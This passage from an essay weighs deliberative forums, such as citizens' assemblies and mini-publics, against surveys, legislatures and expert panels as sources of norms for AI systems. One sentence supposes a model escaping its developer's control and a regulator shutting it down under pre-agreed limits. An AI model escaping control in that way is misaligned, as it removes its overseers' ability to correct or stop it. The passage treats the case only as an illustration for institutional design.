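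Lafont answers that a person can choose carefully whom to defer to and still have no reason to expect decisions that match her own values and aims. She calls this politically blind deference. Someone who knows nothing about steel can rely on an engineer who shares her aims, so ignorance of the subject is not the problem. Free consent does not solve the problem, because citizens who hand all decisions to a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later.

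Goodin's viewer may not be deferring at all. Once she accepts the point about party campaigns, she is relying on an argument that would be just as good coming from a neighbour. Lafont makes the same observation about citizens who check a mini-public's materials for themselves. A forum can therefore be very useful to people who have no duty to defer to it, provided it publishes its reasons as well as its votes.

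Goodin also points out that Lafont does not expect everyone to endorse every ordinary law. She asks that citizens be able to contest a law and get either proper reasons for it or a change. A forum whose decisions voters or courts can overturn seems able to meet that standard. Other replies try to leave fewer people out. According to *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the debate, the political theorist Mark Warren suggests holding many mini-publics, so that people can follow the ones they care about and knowingly trust the rest. Fishkin would have nearly everyone deliberate on a national Deliberation Day. He concedes that a mini-public without mass participation is only second best.

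Lafont thinks mini-publics should start public debates, not end them. She responds to the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of politicians who exploit a horrific crime to demand harsher sentences. Pettit would give control of sentencing to a commission that includes representatives of the public. Lafont replies that most Europeans are safe from a campaign to restore the death penalty because they have already settled the question among themselves. A commission that bypassed the public would leave people as easy to manipulate as before. She would rather let minorities use a mini-public's results to challenge the majority. If a representative sample adopts the minority's view after hearing the evidence, everyone else has a reason to look at that evidence too.

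### Norms for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought this debate to AI in a 2020 article, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argued that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to discover the one true moral theory and build it into machines. One way to find such principles is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Judging by the justice experiments, people might readily agree that an AI system should protect everyone's privacy up to some minimum, and then disagree about where the minimum lies.

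A company that consults the public can make either claim. When OpenAI compared people's rankings with its own rules and decided which changes to adopt, it treated the public's views as evidence and kept the final decision for itself. That is a legitimate use of a consultation, but it would not entitle OpenAI to say the public had agreed to the rules.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes dividing the work by task. An assembly would decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and would later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed and expertise and the details may be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set in advance. For example, an assembly might decide that a regulator may shut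 down a commercial model for three days without a court order, but may not read its users' conversations. If a model then escaped its developer's control, the regulator could respond without waiting for an assembly to meet.

The proposal fits Habermas's distinction between establishing facts and justifying norms, but the two tasks are hard to separate. Members need risk estimates to judge how much risk is acceptable, and experts' estimates often contain value judgments, like the discount rate in the Danish consensus conference. A later review also depends on the experts' account of what went wrong. Xiyue's main example is the French climate convention, which turned a general goal into detailed proposals. The government then rejected or weakened many of them, so the example is better evidence that an assembly can form a judgment than that it can get a government to act on it.

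Forums also have alternatives, which differ in the evidence they give about people's considered views and in the control they give the people a norm will affect.

| Source of norms for AI | Evidence about considered views | Control for the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Many people's views, mostly without much thought | None, unless someone acts on the answers |
| Elected legislature | Public argument, mixed with party interests | Voters can remove the members |
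| Expert panel | Good on facts, no special standing on values | None directly |
| Citizens' forum | A sample's considered views, plus any shared bias | A few take part; the rest need another way to object |
| Predicted idealized values | Unknown, because nobody can check the prediction | None |

The last row describes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on it. The proposal relies on the evidential claim but uses no forum. A perfect prediction would be better evidence than any assembly could provide, but people would have to take its accuracy on trust, since nobody can observe full-consideration attitudes. Early evidence is discouraging, since AI agents built from the survey records of South Koreans could not reproduce how a real panel changed its mind, a much easier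 task than predicting what humanity would want.

No option in the table is best in both columns, which is a reason to combine options. A legislature could commission a forum before it regulates AI, publish the members' reasons and explain publicly where it departs from their recommendations. The forum would supply evidence and arguments, while legislators, whom voters can remove, would keep the authority to decide. This works less well for AI systems used across the world, because most users cannot vote for the legislature that regulates the developer. Landemore's proposed assembly for all of humanity would at least give some of those users a seat.

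People not yet born cannot take part in any forum. A norm about nuclear waste or advanced AI may affect them more than anyone now alive, so such a norm can never meet the condition that everyone affected takes part. The authority claim therefore fails for them. The evidential claim holds only if living people can work out what later generations would accept. Organizers can ask a few members to argue for those who will live in the valley in 300 years, but nobody from that time can correct them. If living people give too little weight to harms after their deaths, every forum will share that bias, and the results of 25 forums may still agree closely.
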